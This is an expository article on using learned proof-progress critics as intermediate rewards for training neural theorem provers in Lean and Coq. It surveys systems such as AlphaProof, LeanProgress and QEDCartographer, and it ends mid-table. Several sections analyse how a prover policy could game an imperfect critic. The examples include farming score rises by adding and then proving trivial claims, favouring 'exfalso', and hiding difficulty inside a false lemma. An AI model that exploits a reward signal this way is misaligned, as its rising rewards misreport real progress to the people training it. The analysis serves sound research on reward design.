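# Learned proof-progress critics as step-by-step rewards for training formal theorem provers

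## Proof states, sparse rewards and what a critic adds

A formal theorem prover is a program that writes mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for another program, a proof assistant such as Lean, HOL4 or Coq (now Rocq), to check. Researchers have trained neural networks to find these proofs, often by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The proof assistant makes the reward very reliable because it accepts or rejects each finished proof. But the reward comes only once a proof is finished, and on a hard theorem the model may never finish one. A learned critic is a second model that scores the unfinished proof along the way.

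### From a goal to a checked proof

Take the claim that the square of any natural number from 2 upwards is larger than the number itself. In Lean it looks like this:

```
theorem sq_gt (n : ℕ) (h : n ≥ 2) : n ^ 2 > n := by
```

The word `by` opens a proof by tactics, and Lean then displays the proof state:

```
n : ℕ
h : n ≥ 2
⊢ n ^ 2 > n
```

The lines above ⊢ are the hypotheses, the facts available at this point, and the line after it is the goal. A tactic is a command that transforms the state. According to the Lean reference manual, a tactic either fails or succeeds with a list of further goals, and the proof is complete when that list is empty. The tactics assemble a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument. The kernel, a small trusted program inside Lean, checks that term independently, so a bug in a tactic can cause a confusing error message but not an incorrect proof.

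Here are three tactics that Lean will run on the state above.

| Tactic | What remains to prove | Can any tactic finish the proof from here? |
|---|---|---|
| `nlinarith` | nothing | The proof is already complete |
| `clear h` | `n : ℕ ⊢ n ^ 2 > n` | No: the claim is false for n = 0 and n = 1 |
| `exfalso` | `n : ℕ, h : n ≥ 2 ⊢ False` | No: n = 2 satisfies `h`, so `h` contains no contradiction |

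The tactic `nlinarith` handles inequalities. It extends `linarith`, which negates the goal and looks for a contradiction among the hypotheses, according to the documentation of Mathlib (Lean's community library of formalised mathematics). According to an older edition of that documentation, `nlinarith` adds squares and products of pairs of comparisons to the hypotheses. Here the negated goal is n² ≤ n, and multiplying `h` by itself gives (n − 2)² ≥ 0, or n² − 4n + 4 ≥ 0. Since n² ≤ n, it follows that n − 4n + 4 ≥ 0, so 3n ≤ 4, which contradicts n ≥ 2.

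The other two moves raise no error, but each leaves a goal that does not follow from its hypotheses and so cannot be proved. `clear h` deletes the hypothesis that made the claim true. `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, which is sensible when the hypotheses contradict one another (n ≥ 2 together with n < 1, say) but leaves an unprovable goal when they don't. Both new states are also shorter than the one before, so they might be mistaken for progress.

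Tactics can also fail on true goals. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a Lean user reports that `nlinarith` proved 20x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0 for real x but failed on 19x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0, although both are true. How far a state is from a finished proof therefore depends on the available tactics as well as the mathematics.

### Why a reward for finished proofs teaches little

The policy is the model that proposes the next tactic. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose network reads the proof state as text and returns candidate tactics and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof will be. AlphaProof works one tactic at a time, as does the much smaller open prover in *Reap* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Other provers write a whole proof at once, which leaves no natural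 point at which to score a state.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the simplest reward scheme, in which a proof earns +1 when all of it is correct and every step before that earns 0. Success becomes rarer as proofs get longer, which leaves a policy little to learn from. Suppose the policy independently picks a workable tactic with probability 1/4 at each state and cannot recover from a wrong pick. It then proves the running theorem, which needs one tactic, in about one attempt in 4. The success rate falls to one in 256 for a four-tactic proof, one in 65,536 for eight tactics, and about one in 16.8 million for twelve. If each training batch includes 32 attempts at an eight-tactic theorem, about one batch in 2,000 will contain a success. In the other batches, every attempt at that theorem earns 0, so the rewards don't distinguish good tactics from bad ones.

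The assumptions are crude, since most theorems have many proofs and a real prover can back up after a mistake, but the measured computing times look similar. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, spent about 21,000 CPU days trying to prove or disprove some 82,000 Lean statements. They settled 17.0% of the statements, which took 331 CPU days, and the other 98.5% of the computing time yielded nothing. The number of proofs they found also fell almost log-linearly with proof length, as it would if every step had the same chance of success, although the mix of easy and hard statements in their dataset must account for some of the decline too.

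A policy that improves enough to pick well half the time would need 256 attempts on average at the eight-tactic theorem instead of 65,536. *BFS-Prover* (2025) trained its prover by expert iteration, a repeated cycle of searching for proofs and training the model on them. The mean length of the proofs the prover found tended to rise from round to round, which fits this arithmetic. So a policy can overcome the sparse-reward problem by itself if it starts with enough theorems within reach, but theorems beyond that reach remain a problem.

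Even a successful attempt is hard to learn from, because the reward covers the whole attempt. An attempt with eleven good tactics and one fatal `clear h` gets the same 0 as an attempt with twelve bad ones, and a successful proof gets credit for its pointless steps too. In AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues depart from the textbook reward by giving −1 for every tactic, so that training favours short proofs. This reward determines which of two finished proofs is better. At the first step of the running theorem, however, `nlinarith` and `clear h` both receive −1, and they differ only in what happens afterwards.

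An obvious remedy is to reward visible signs of progress. *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) did this for the proof assistant HOL4 with hand-set rewards. The agent received 0.1 when a tactic produced new subgoals, 0.2 when it solved one and −0.1 for any other outcome, plus 5 or 15 for a complete proof, depending on difficulty. A failed attempt received −5, which the paper explained made the agent less inclined to collect rewards for "irrelevant progress". The size of the penalty makes sense, since an attempt could last 50 steps and opening new subgoals at every step would otherwise have earned 5 before discounting, as much as proving one of the easier theorems. This is an early form of the problem with learned critics, although the flawed measure of progress here was a rule and not a model.

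Counting goals would not help with the running theorem, because there is one goal both before and after `clear h`, and the same holds for `exfalso`. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried a hand-written reward based on goal counts and got slightly worse results than with a plain reward for success or failure. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) derives tactic-level rewards from Lean's response to each tactic, without a learned critic. That signal is not enough here either, because Lean runs all three tactics without an error.

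### Subgoals and the search tree

Some tactics leave more than one goal. In the running proof, `have k : n * n ≥ 2 * n` states an intermediate claim and leaves two subgoals. The proof must establish both the claim itself and the original inequality, which now has `k` among its hypotheses. With `have k : n * n ≥ 3 * n`, the original inequality would still follow easily from `k`, but the claim is false at n = 2, so the whole state would be unprovable.

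A score for a proof state has to reflect that every open goal must be proved. If a model gives two subgoals chances of 0.9 and 0 of being proved, multiplying them correctly gives the state a score of 0, while averaging them gives 0.45, which is far too high. Hubert and colleagues instead score the remaining work, counting only the tactics in the longest branch. They note that this encourages the agent to split a goal into parts of balanced difficulty. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026), a theoretical analysis of provers, treats the full collection of open goals as the state, since a single goal omits the others that remain to be proved.

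Proof search explores many partial proofs at once and arranges them in a tree. The starting state is the root, and each tactic that runs without error adds a new state below the one it was applied to. If the branches at a node are alternative tactics, only one has to succeed (an OR node), but if they are subgoals, all of them must (an AND node). The tree grows very fast, so the search program needs a rule for which state to expand next. It can use the policy's own probabilities or a critic's scores.

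*QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in Coq, the theorem that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. Its policy gives the tactic `intros` a probability of 52% and `induction n` 21%. The proof needs induction, but an older prover that follows such probabilities depth-first stays in the `intros` branch until it runs out of time (the example deliberately sets a short limit). QEDCartographer's critic estimates how many steps remain. Its estimate is 4.0 after `intros` and 6.0 after `induction n`, so this search also starts with `intros`. The next states on that branch have estimates of 6.1, 7.2 and 7.6, so the search switches to the induction branch, which now has the lowest estimate, and finds the proof.

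The figure of 4.0 was too optimistic. Induction would still have worked after `intros`, but the policy did not propose it there because that order was very rare in its training data. The search wasted a few tactic calls because of the mistake.

### What the critic adds, and where it can go wrong

A good critic gives the prover feedback sooner. On the running theorem, its score would drop to its lowest value right after `clear h`. Without a critic, the attempt would continue until its budget ran out and then earn 0, like any other failure. Some critics predict the chance of completing the proof and others predict the number of tactics left, but both kinds are trained on labels from earlier proof attempts. They can therefore estimate whether a goal is provable only by generalizing from those attempts to similar states, and the similarity may be superficial.

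Sonoda and colleagues give a definition that makes "too optimistic" exact. V(s) is the probability that a given policy reaches a finished proof from state s within a fixed budget of calls to the proof assistant. For the best possible policy, V(s) is 1 if a proof within the budget exists and 0 otherwise. For an actual policy, it can be anything from 0 to 1. In the running theorem, a policy that tries `nlinarith` a quarter of the time has V = 0.25 at the start with one call left, and after `clear h` every policy has V = 0 whatever the budget. A state is overrated if the critic scores it well above V. A state can therefore be overrated for one policy and fairly scored for a stronger one, as the state after `intros` would be if the policy learned to propose induction there.

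How much an overrated state matters depends on how the scores are used. Most critics for formal provers rank states during search, as in the Coq work above. Wu, Huang and colleagues report that search found proofs with a mean length of 1.66 when it followed the policy's probabilities and 4.44 when it followed a critic. This difference is weak evidence of the critic's accuracy, because the two searches may have solved different problems. The team also acknowledges that it had no stable metric for its critics.

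A critic can also select training data. In the same project, it scored every statement that remained unproved, and the team then searched for proofs only for the half it rated most likely to be solvable. The critic's errors waste computing time on overrated statements and leave underrated ones out of training. Every proof added to the training set is still valid, because Lean has checked it.

The third use is to train the prover with the scores as rewards, and there are few examples of this. *LeanProgress* (2025), which introduces a predictor of remaining steps to guide search, proposes it as future work. The agent would learn from continuous feedback on partial progress instead of a single verdict at the end. Overrating a state does a different kind of harm when scores are used as rewards, because training changes the policy to fit them.

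Suppose a critic assigns invented scores of 0.5 to the running theorem's first state, 0.7 to the state after `clear h` and 0.8 to the state after `exfalso`. A search program guided by these scores would expand the `exfalso` state first, make no progress and try another state. The error can do more harm in training if the policy is rewarded for each rise in score and loses nothing when the attempt fails. (Potential-based shaping, a stricter way to reward changes in score, is meant to prevent this.) `exfalso` then receives a reward of 0.3, and training makes it more frequent on similar states. As long as the policy also tries `nlinarith`, the reward for a finished proof can outweigh the 0.3. On a theorem that the policy never proves, no such reward arrives, and `exfalso` may receive the highest reward of any move in the batch. The critic's errors are therefore corrected least on the theorems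 where a critic is most needed.

Sonoda and colleagues analyze a prover that always takes the tactic with the highest learned score, so the scores rank tactics and are not used as rewards. If no score is off by more than ε, the prover's success rate falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε times the average number of calls it makes per theorem. If ε is 0.01 and the prover averages ten calls, the gap is at most 0.2. The bound holds only in the region of states that the training data cover, and Sonoda and colleagues warn that it no longer applies to a new prover that leaves this region. This is a further reason for caution about reward training, which produces a new prover at every update.

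The central question about using a critic's scores as rewards is whether the policy learns to reach states the critic overrates instead of states nearer a proof. If it did, its rewards would go up while it finished fewer proofs than it should, although the kernel would still reject every false proof. A critic's good performance in search does not settle the question, because there the policy never trains on the scores.

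## Choosing what the critic should predict

A critic's training labels determine what its score means. A score of 0.7 might be the probability of finishing the proof, or a higher probability discounted because the remaining proof is long, and we can't tell whether a state is overrated without knowing which. All the critics in this section guided search and none supplied rewards, so the remarks below about what a reward would encourage are deductions from the formulas.

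### Five targets for the same state

Suppose a policy starts from some proof state with a fixed budget. It finishes the proof in 3 tactics in half of its attempts, finishes in 23 in a quarter, and fails in the remaining quarter. The table shows what a perfect critic, which predicts the average label, would output for this state under each target.

| Target | Label for one attempt | Perfect critic's output |
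|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1 for a finished proof, 0 otherwise | 0.75 |
| Discounted success | 0.99^d for a proof finished in d steps, 0 otherwise | 0.68 |
| Remaining steps | d, for finished proofs only | 9.7 |
| Remaining steps in bins | the bin that contains d, for finished proofs only | 2/3 on the bin with 3, 1/3 on the bin with 23 |
| Preference between two states | which of the two is better | any number, if its gaps from other scores are right |

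The targets can rank states differently. Suppose the policy always succeeds from a second state, but only after 30 tactics. That state's chance of success is 1 and its discounted success is 0.74, so both targets rank it above the first state. The remaining-step target ranks it far below, at 30 steps against 9.7, because failed attempts from the first state have no label. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 also reverses the discounted-success ranking, with the first state at 0.39 and the second at 0.04.

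The outputs also depend on the budget. On the running theorem, the policy that picks `nlinarith` a quarter of the time has a 0.25 chance of success with one call, but 1 − 0.75^10, or 0.94, with ten calls if it can return to the start after each failure. If a team labels states by running a ten-call search and then uses the critic to reward single attempts, the critic would overrate the starting state even if it had learned its labels perfectly.

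### Success, with a small discount for distance

*Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) describes rlCoP, a first-order logic prover with an early critic of this kind. rlCoP is a connection prover, which starts from the axioms and the negated theorem and grows a tree of formulas until every branch contains a contradiction. Its moves are single inferences, not tactics, but its open branches correspond to open goals.

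rlCoP ran 2,000 simulated continuations before committing to each inference, and its critic was trained on the states along the committed path. If the search found a proof, each of these states received the label 0.99^d, where d was its distance in inferences from the finished proof. If the search failed, they all received 0. The discount is mild, since 0.99^69 is about one half, but the label still combines the chance of success with the distance to a proof. A state that is 69 inferences from certain success gets the same score as a state with an even chance of finishing at once.

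A perfect critic for these labels would output the discounted chance that the whole search, including the current policy and critic, succeeds within its limit of 200,000 inferences. The team trained each new critic on data from all previous rounds, so even a perfect one would have averaged over earlier, weaker versions of the prover and underrated states that only the latest version could solve.

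The experiments fit the idea that a critic is specific to the policy it was trained with. On 2,003 problems from the Mizar mathematical library, rlCoP solved 770 without learning. A learned critic alone raised this to 856 in its best round, a learned policy alone reached 1,087, and the two together solved 1,235 in the twentieth round. When Kaliszyk and colleagues replaced the final critic with the best one from the critic-only runs, the total fell to 1,144. That critic had learned from a prover with no learned policy, although it may also have had less training data. These counts don't reflect speed, which the learned guidance cut from about 65,000 inferences per second to 16,000.

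### Counting the steps that remain

*LeanProgress* predicts the number of tactics left in a proof. To get labels, the team ran best-first search on statements from Mathlib and Lean Workbook Plus using Reprover, a Lean prover that retrieves library theorems to help it propose tactics. They collected about 80,000 proofs, keeping the shortest when the search found several for the same theorem. They labeled the l-th state in a proof of length n with n − l.

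A perfect critic would predict the length of the shortest proof that Reprover's search finds, given that it finds one. More search could lower a label but not raise it. The target is weaker because states from which the search always fails never enter the training data. A state from which Reprover finishes a proof once in a hundred attempts gets the same label as one from which it always succeeds, if every proof it finds from either state takes 3 tactics.

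Most of the proofs were very short, and the average length was 2.47 steps. To raise the share of long proofs, the team kept 1% of the data from proofs of 1 to 5 steps, 30% from 6 to 10, 50% from 11 to 15, 70% from 16 to 20, and all of it from longer proofs. The average length rose to 10.1 steps.

This balancing changes the critic's best prediction when it can't tell short proofs from long ones. Suppose the opening states of a 3-step proof and a 25-step proof look the same to the model, and the 3-step kind is 100 times as common. *LeanProgress* minimizes squared error, so its best prediction for these states is 3.2 steps on the original data and 14 on the balanced data, where the two kinds are equally common. A prover that mostly works on short proofs would get pessimistic scores for such states.

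The predictor is a fine-tuned language model with 1.3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The team tested it on 8,820 proof states from theorems outside the training set. One version took only the current state as input, and the other also took the tactics that led to it.

| Proof length | Test states | Exactly right, state only | Mean error in steps | Exactly right, with history | Mean error in steps |
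|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2,820 | 70.5% | 1.48 | 78.5% | 1.12 |
| 6–10 | 1,170 | 58.3% | 3.05 | 62.1% | 2.95 |
| 11–15 | 567 | 49.2% | 6.95 | 69.8% | 4.15 |
| 16–20 | 563 | 61.8% | 4.25 | 75.4% | 2.85 |
| 21 or more | 3,700 | 61.1% | 8.45 | 78.2% | 5.05 |
| All | 8,820 | 62.5% | 5.08 | 75.8% | 3.15 |

The model's average error is 3.15 steps, but it is exactly right on 75.8% of states, so its average miss on the others must be about 13 steps. Oddly, it gets the exact count more often for the longest proofs than for proofs of 6 to 10 steps, perhaps because the long proofs that search finds are repetitive and so easy to count. The test set also has the balanced mix of lengths, with 42% of its states in the longest group, so the overall figures don't describe the states a prover would usually meet.

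Proof history helps the critic because the training labels describe the rest of one particular proof, and the earlier tactics are a clue to which proof it was. *LeanProgress* suggests, for example, that these tactics show whether a proof keeps applying the same technique. But the work left in a Lean proof depends on the current state and not on the route to it. If these predictions were used as rewards, the same state could receive different rewards depending on how the policy had reached it.

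During search, *LeanProgress* combines the predicted step count with the policy's probabilities. The usual rule for best-first search, used since GPT-f (an early language-model prover), expands the state whose tactics have the highest total log-probability. *LeanProgress* gives this total a weight of 0.8 and the negated, rescaled step count a weight of 0.2. With a limit of two minutes per theorem, this raised the share of Mathlib test theorems proved from 41.4% to 45.2%. Equal weights gave 44.5%. A more accurate step predictor, exactly right on 79.4% of states, raised the share to 46.4%.

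When the search followed predicted steps alone, it proved only 18.5%. The predictor therefore adds some information to the policy's probabilities but is a poor guide without them, probably because it learned only from states on successful proofs, while most states that a search opens do not lead to a proof. The same problem could affect reward training, where the critic would have to score every state the policy reaches.

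### Predicting a distribution instead of one number

In the earlier example, a prediction of 9.7 tactics matches neither the attempts that take 3 nor those that take 23. A critic can avoid this by dividing the possible numbers of tactics into bins and predicting a probability for each. AlphaProof's critic uses 64 bins, according to Hubert and colleagues, but AlphaProof then averages over them, so its search doesn't use the spread.

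AlphaProof's value for a state is −T, where T is the number of tactics in the longest branch of the remaining proof. During the main training phase, 10% of each batch came from human proofs in Mathlib and 90% from proofs and disproofs the system had found. The critic did not learn from failed attempts. A perfect critic would therefore output the average T over the proofs in this mixture, which came from many versions of the network. The search budget started at 250 simulations per attempt and grew with repeated failures up to a cap of 16,000, so labels for harder problems tended to come from larger searches. Errors in the critic's predictions counted for a thousandth as much as errors in the policy's, which makes it hard to know how close to perfect the critic came.

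The search converts T into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula

Q = 0.99^(T − 1)

A state 5 tactics from the end scores 0.96, and one 8 tactics away scores 0.93. An untried tactic gets its parent's estimate plus 32 steps, so if the parent has 8 steps left, the tactic gets 40 steps and a score of 0.68. The formula resembles the discounted success of the 2018 connection prover but leaves out failures. A score of 0.96 therefore means that proofs from such states are short when AlphaProof finds them, but it does not measure how often AlphaProof finds them.

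AlphaProof used these scores only to direct its search. According to Hubert and colleagues, the policy learned by imitating the tactics in verified proofs, so training did not directly reward it for reaching states with high scores. The critic in Reap, the smaller open prover, is also trained to predict a cost.

### Learning from pairs of states

Judging which of two proof states is better can be easier than putting a number on either. In the usual method, the critic gives each state a score c, and the predicted chance that state A is better than state B is 1/(1 + e^(c(B) − c(A))). Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that the first is better. The critic in InternLM2.5-StepProver learned from such comparisons.

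A preference critic is trained only on the gaps between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and the critic cannot by itself show that a state is hopeless. If the pairs always come from the same theorem, scores for different theorems are not comparable either. If the label always favours the state nearer the end of a known proof, the training target determines the order of the scores but not the size of the gaps, because widening the gaps always reduces the training error further. The labels also depend on which prover found that proof.

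Because a preference critic's scores have no fixed zero, the critic has to read the whole state at once instead of scoring each goal separately and adding the results. Adding 5 to every goal's score would leave the training comparisons between single goals unchanged, but it would raise the total for a one-goal state by 5 and for a two-goal state by 10.

### Combining the scores of several subgoals

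Suppose one subgoal needs 3 more steps and the policy has a 0.9 chance of proving it, while another needs 5 more steps and the policy has a 0.5 chance. Multiplying the chances gives 0.45. Adding the steps gives 8, and counting only the harder subgoal gives 5.

Before it had a learned critic, rlCoP scored a state at 0.95 to the power of the number of open goals, a crude way of multiplying the goals' chances of being proved. Kaliszyk and colleagues reasoned that if the goals are independent, each extra one reduces the chance of finishing within the limit by a constant factor. Like any goal count, the formula gives an easy goal the same weight as an impossible one.

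*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) multiplied learned estimates instead. It gave a goal the value 1 if the search had already solved it, 0 if it was invalid, and otherwise the critic's estimate of the chance that it could be solved. A parent goal's value was the product of its subgoals' values, and the search averaged these products over its visits to each tactic. The paper assumes for simplicity that the subgoals are independent.

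Multiplying the goals' separate success probabilities assumes the goals are independent, and when they aren't, the product can be too high or too low. A proof that some number x satisfies both x > 2 and x < 2 may leave two goals with x still undecided. Each is easy alone (take 3 for the first and 0 for the second), but no x solves both, so the product is too high. A shared budget can have the same effect. If ten calls are left and two goals need six calls each, either goal can be proved but not both. But if both goals depend only on the same lemma, and the policy has a 0.5 chance of finding it, the chance of finishing the proof is 0.5, while the product is 0.25.

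### QEDCartographer's values for sets of goals

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues designed QEDCartographer's critic around sets of obligations, Coq's term for open goals. The ideal value of an obligation that needs k steps is γ^k, for a discount γ below 1, and the value of a set is the product of its obligations' values. With γ = 0.9, an obligation one step from completion is worth 0.9 and one five steps away is worth 0.59, so the two together are worth 0.53, or 0.9^6. Multiplying the values therefore adds up the steps, and the search recovers the total by taking a logarithm of each value. HyperTree Proof Search uses a similar product, but QEDCartographer's represents the number of steps left rather than the chance of finding a proof.

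The critic learns from a version of the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over tactics of [γ × product of V(s′) over the obligations s′ that the tactic leaves]

A tactic that closes an obligation leaves no new obligations. The product of no values is 1, so the closed obligation is worth γ without any explicit reward. Because the formula takes a maximum, a perfect critic's output reflects the shortest proof available from the tactics that QEDCartographer's separate tactic predictor proposes, however rarely the predictor would choose them. If every proposed tactic raises an error, the target is 0, even for an obligation that a human could prove.

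Sanchez-Stern and colleagues chose this design to avoid hand-set rewards. They warn that an agent rewarded for simpler goals might learn to run only `exfalso`, and that one penalized for errors might keep running `simpl`, a simplification tactic that never fails. Their equation handles both cases correctly in the limit. If the available tactics run forever without closing the goal, each step multiplies the value by 0.9, and 50 steps reduce it to at most about 0.005. A perfect critic would therefore give 0 to an unprovable `False`, though a trained network only approximates this.

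QEDCartographer's training set was also narrow. The team split human proofs into obligations and removed those whose solutions the tactic predictor could not reproduce. They also dropped obligations with proofs of one or two steps, which had not helped, and those with six or more, which took too long. This left 15,005 obligations. The critic first learned γ^k from the lengths of the human proofs and then learned from its own exploration, starting near the end of each proof and working backwards. A separate store kept the shortest known solution of each obligation and was updated whenever the agent found a shorter one.

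The scores then guided an A* search, which adds the steps already taken to the estimated steps remaining. The numbers in the n + 0 = n example are these totals. After `simpl`, for instance, the proof already had 3 steps and the critic estimated 2.9 more, which gives 5.9. On a benchmark of Coq projects, QEDCartographer proved 21.4% of the test theorems, against 19.8% for Proverbot9001, the depth-first prover in that example. (The paper reports the difference as 186 theorems in one place and 226 in another.) On theorems that both proved, QEDCartographer's proofs averaged 5.86 tactics and Proverbot9001's averaged 7.88. Changing γ from 0.5 to 0.99 made no significant difference.

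In another experiment, the QEDCartographer team tested the critic more directly by removing backtracking, so the prover took the highest-scoring tactic at each step. The test used 3,743 obligations from a verified C compiler, all of which a perfect critic could have proved with the tactics on offer. The prover proved 97.6% of them using the critic's scores and 92.8% using the tactic predictor's own probabilities. Both figures are far above the 18.5% that *LeanProgress* reached with its scores alone. QEDCartographer's critic did learn from dead ends and from its own exploration, but the comparison can't show how much this helped, because the two tests differ in almost every other way, including the length of the proofs.

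### What each rule would encourage

The table tracks the two earlier subgoals through some changes. The 3-step subgoal has a chance of 0.9, the 5-step subgoal 0.5, and the extra 2-step subgoal 0.95.

| Situation | Product of chances | Sum of steps | Hardest subgoal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both subgoals open | 0.45 | 8 | 5 |
| An easy third subgoal added | 0.43 | 10 | 5 |
| The 3-step subgoal finished instead | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
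| The 5-step subgoal finished instead | 0.90 | 3 | 3 |

The hardest-subgoal rule does not penalize the extra subgoal, and it would not penalize ten more like it, although the prover would have to prove them all. It also gives no credit for finishing the 3-step subgoal, which is real progress. As a reward, it would bring back part of the sparse-reward problem, since only work on the hardest branch would count.

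The sum and the product raise the score for every finished subgoal and lower it for every new one. This discourages pointless lemmas, but it also makes a useful lemma look like a step backwards until the policy has proved it. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues point out that with values between 0 and 1, proving an obligation never raises the score by more than creating it lowered the score. If a state is worth 0.59, adding a one-step claim lowers it to 0.53 and proving the claim restores it. This is safe if the reward counts falls as well as rises. If it counts only rises, the policy gains 0.06 each time and can repeat this until its budget runs out. The hardest-subgoal rule prevents this particular exploit because the score doesn't change when the easy claim is added or proved.

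Which rule gives the fairer score depends on how the prover searches. Suppose one tactic splits a 9-step goal into two 5-step goals, and the policy picks a workable tactic half the time at every step. The split looks bad under the sum rule, because the total rises from 9 steps to 11, but good under the hardest-subgoal rule, because the count falls from 9 to 6. A policy that has to get everything right in one pass succeeds once in 512 attempts without the split and once in 2,048 with it. But a search that keeps each finished subgoal and retries the others separately needs roughly 66 attempts with the split, including about 32 for each half.

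AlphaProof searches in the second way, so the hardest-subgoal rule is a reasonable choice. Its search also works on the hardest open subgoal first. For subgoals with 3 and 5 steps left, it compares 1 − Q, which is 0.02 and 0.04, and starts with the larger. This avoids wasting effort on the easy parts of a split that will fail anyway. Hubert and colleagues justify the hardest-subgoal rule by its incentive towards balanced splits, but they do not test it against the sum. If the same critic were used to reward single-pass attempts, it would favour splits that make success less likely.

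None of these rules can correct a bad score for an individual subgoal. Suppose the policy introduces the false claim n·n ≥ 3n in the running theorem, and a critic trained only on successful proofs predicts 2 steps for the claim and 1 for the original inequality. The sum is 3 and the maximum is 2, so the state looks nearly finished. If the critic instead predicts chances of success of 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.76, although the true chance is 0. A policy rewarded for such scores could learn to move the difficulty of a theorem into a false claim that the critic rates as easy.

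## Labelling states, and the problem of goals that cannot be proved

A critic can give the false claim n·n ≥ 3n a good score because its training data may contain no false goals. If the data come from finished proofs, every state in them is provable, since the rest of the proof completes it. Search trees also include states where the search failed, but the failure doesn't show whether the goal was false or only too hard. Labelling a state unprovable with certainty requires refuting it.

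### What finished proofs leave out

The critics in *LeanProgress* and AlphaProof, which both guide search, learned from finished proofs. Neither would have met the state that `clear h` leaves in the running theorem:

```
n : ℕ
⊢ n ^ 2 > n
```

The goal `n : ℕ ⊢ n ^ 2 > n` is false at n = 0 and n = 1, but it differs by one symbol from `n : ℕ ⊢ n ^ 2 ≥ n`, which is true and easy to prove. Labels from finished proofs don't constrain a critic's prediction for the false goal, so two critics could fit every label equally well while one predicts 1 step and the other 60. I expect the low prediction to be more common because the two goals look so similar, but that is a guess about how critics generalize.

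Some critics have no score for a state that cannot be proved. In *HunyuanProver*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a critic to guide a Lean prover's search by predicting how many proof steps remain. Its predictions run from 1 to 64, and any proof with more than 64 steps left counts as 64, so the worst score means that the proof has at least 64 steps left.

Lean accepts `clear h` because a tactic only has to guarantee that if the new goals are provable, the old goal is too. The old goal can be provable when the new ones are not. Lean also accepts the following four common ways of turning a provable goal into an unprovable one. The first three start from the running theorem, and the last starts from the goal `∃ m, n < m ∧ m < n ^ 2` with the same `h`.

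| Move | Tactic | Goal afterwards | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a hypothesis | `clear h` | `n ^ 2 > n`, without `h` | n = 0 |
| Strengthening the goal | `suffices k : n ^ 2 > 2 * n by linarith` | `n ^ 2 > 2 * n` | n = 2 |
| Generalizing too far | `generalize n ^ 2 = m` | `m > n` | n = 2, m = 0 |
| Choosing the wrong witness | `refine ⟨n + 2, ?_⟩` | `n < n + 2 ∧ n + 2 < n ^ 2` | n = 2 |

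None of these moves is always a mistake. The witness n + 1 would have worked, many proofs by induction need a more general goal, and `clear h` does no harm if another hypothesis, such as `3 * n > 5`, already implies that n is at least 2. So a list of dangerous tactics is not enough, and each state needs its own label.

### Unproved is not the same as unprovable

Search trees contain many states that never led to a proof. For a second critic in *HunyuanProver*, also used only in search, Li and colleagues labelled each state in a search tree +1 if it led to a finished proof and −1 if it did not. These labels take little extra compute because the search has already been run, but a −1 can mean several things.

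A state labelled −1 may be unprovable, its proof may be too long for the budget, or it may be provable but not needed for the proof the search found. The search stops when it finds a proof, so states on other branches get −1 even if a few more calls would have finished them. In the proof that n + 0 = n, a search that succeeds through `induction n` would give −1 to the state after `intros`, although induction works from there too. The previous critic also influences the labels, because it guides the search that produces them. If it scores a state so low that the search never expands it, the state gets −1 and the next critic learns the same low score. If it scores a state too high, the search keeps expanding that state, and the resulting failures can correct the score.

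Sonoda and colleagues separate three properties that such a label could describe. A goal is provable if it has a finite proof of any length. It is provable within a budget B if some sequence of at most B calls to the proof assistant completes it. The third property is V, the chance that a particular prover proves the goal within that budget. They call the average of V over a stream of problems statistical provability. A goal with V above 0 is provable within the budget, and a goal provable within the budget is provable, but neither converse holds.

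The table applies these definitions to a budget of eight calls. The prover is the simple policy described earlier, which picks a workable tactic a quarter of the time and can't recover from a wrong pick.

| Starting state | Provable? | Provable within 8 calls? | V for this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running theorem | Yes | Yes | 1/4 |
| A theorem that needs 8 tactics | Yes | Yes | 1/65,536 |
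| A theorem that needs 12 tactics | Yes | No | 0 |
| The running theorem after `clear h` | No | No | 0 |

A single attempt will almost certainly fail from each of the last three states, so all three get a negative label. That label is fine as a measurement of V, but it is wrong about provability for two of the states. Whether failed searches produce bad labels therefore depends on what the critic is supposed to predict. V is the right target for judging whether a state is overrated for the current policy. However, as with rlCoP, labels from weaker versions of the prover underrate some states unless the team retrains the critic on newly reached ones.

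### How noisy the labels are

One attempt is a crude measurement even of V. In *VERITAS*, Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the same Lean prover three times on 69 theorems that quick sampling had left unsolved. It solved 34 of them in every run, 8 in only some runs, and 27 in none. So 8 of the 42 theorems that the prover could solve would have received a negative label from at least one run. With a different language model, this happened to 11 of 60.

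Sonoda and colleagues include label noise in their bound on how far a learned prover falls short of the best possible one. If a team samples N pairs of a state and a tactic and makes m attempts from each, the noise adds

2 × √( ln(4N/δ) / (2m) )

to the possible error in the scores, where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, one attempt per pair gives 5.2, which says nothing about a score between 0 and 1. Getting the term down to 0.1 takes about 2,700 attempts per pair. The formula covers the worst case over all pairs at once, and a real critic can average over similar states, so it may need far fewer. But the bound also assumes that the labels average out to the success rate of the best possible prover. Real attempts average out to the success rate of the prover that made them, and more attempts do not remove that difference.

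AlphaProof's results give an idea of how many goals labelled negative would actually be provable. Hubert and colleagues report the share of formalized International Mathematical Olympiad problems it solved at several computing budgets, measured in time on Google's TPU chips. At the two larger budgets, the system also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

| Compute per problem | Number theory solved | Combinatorics solved |
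|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 38.6% | 11.2% |
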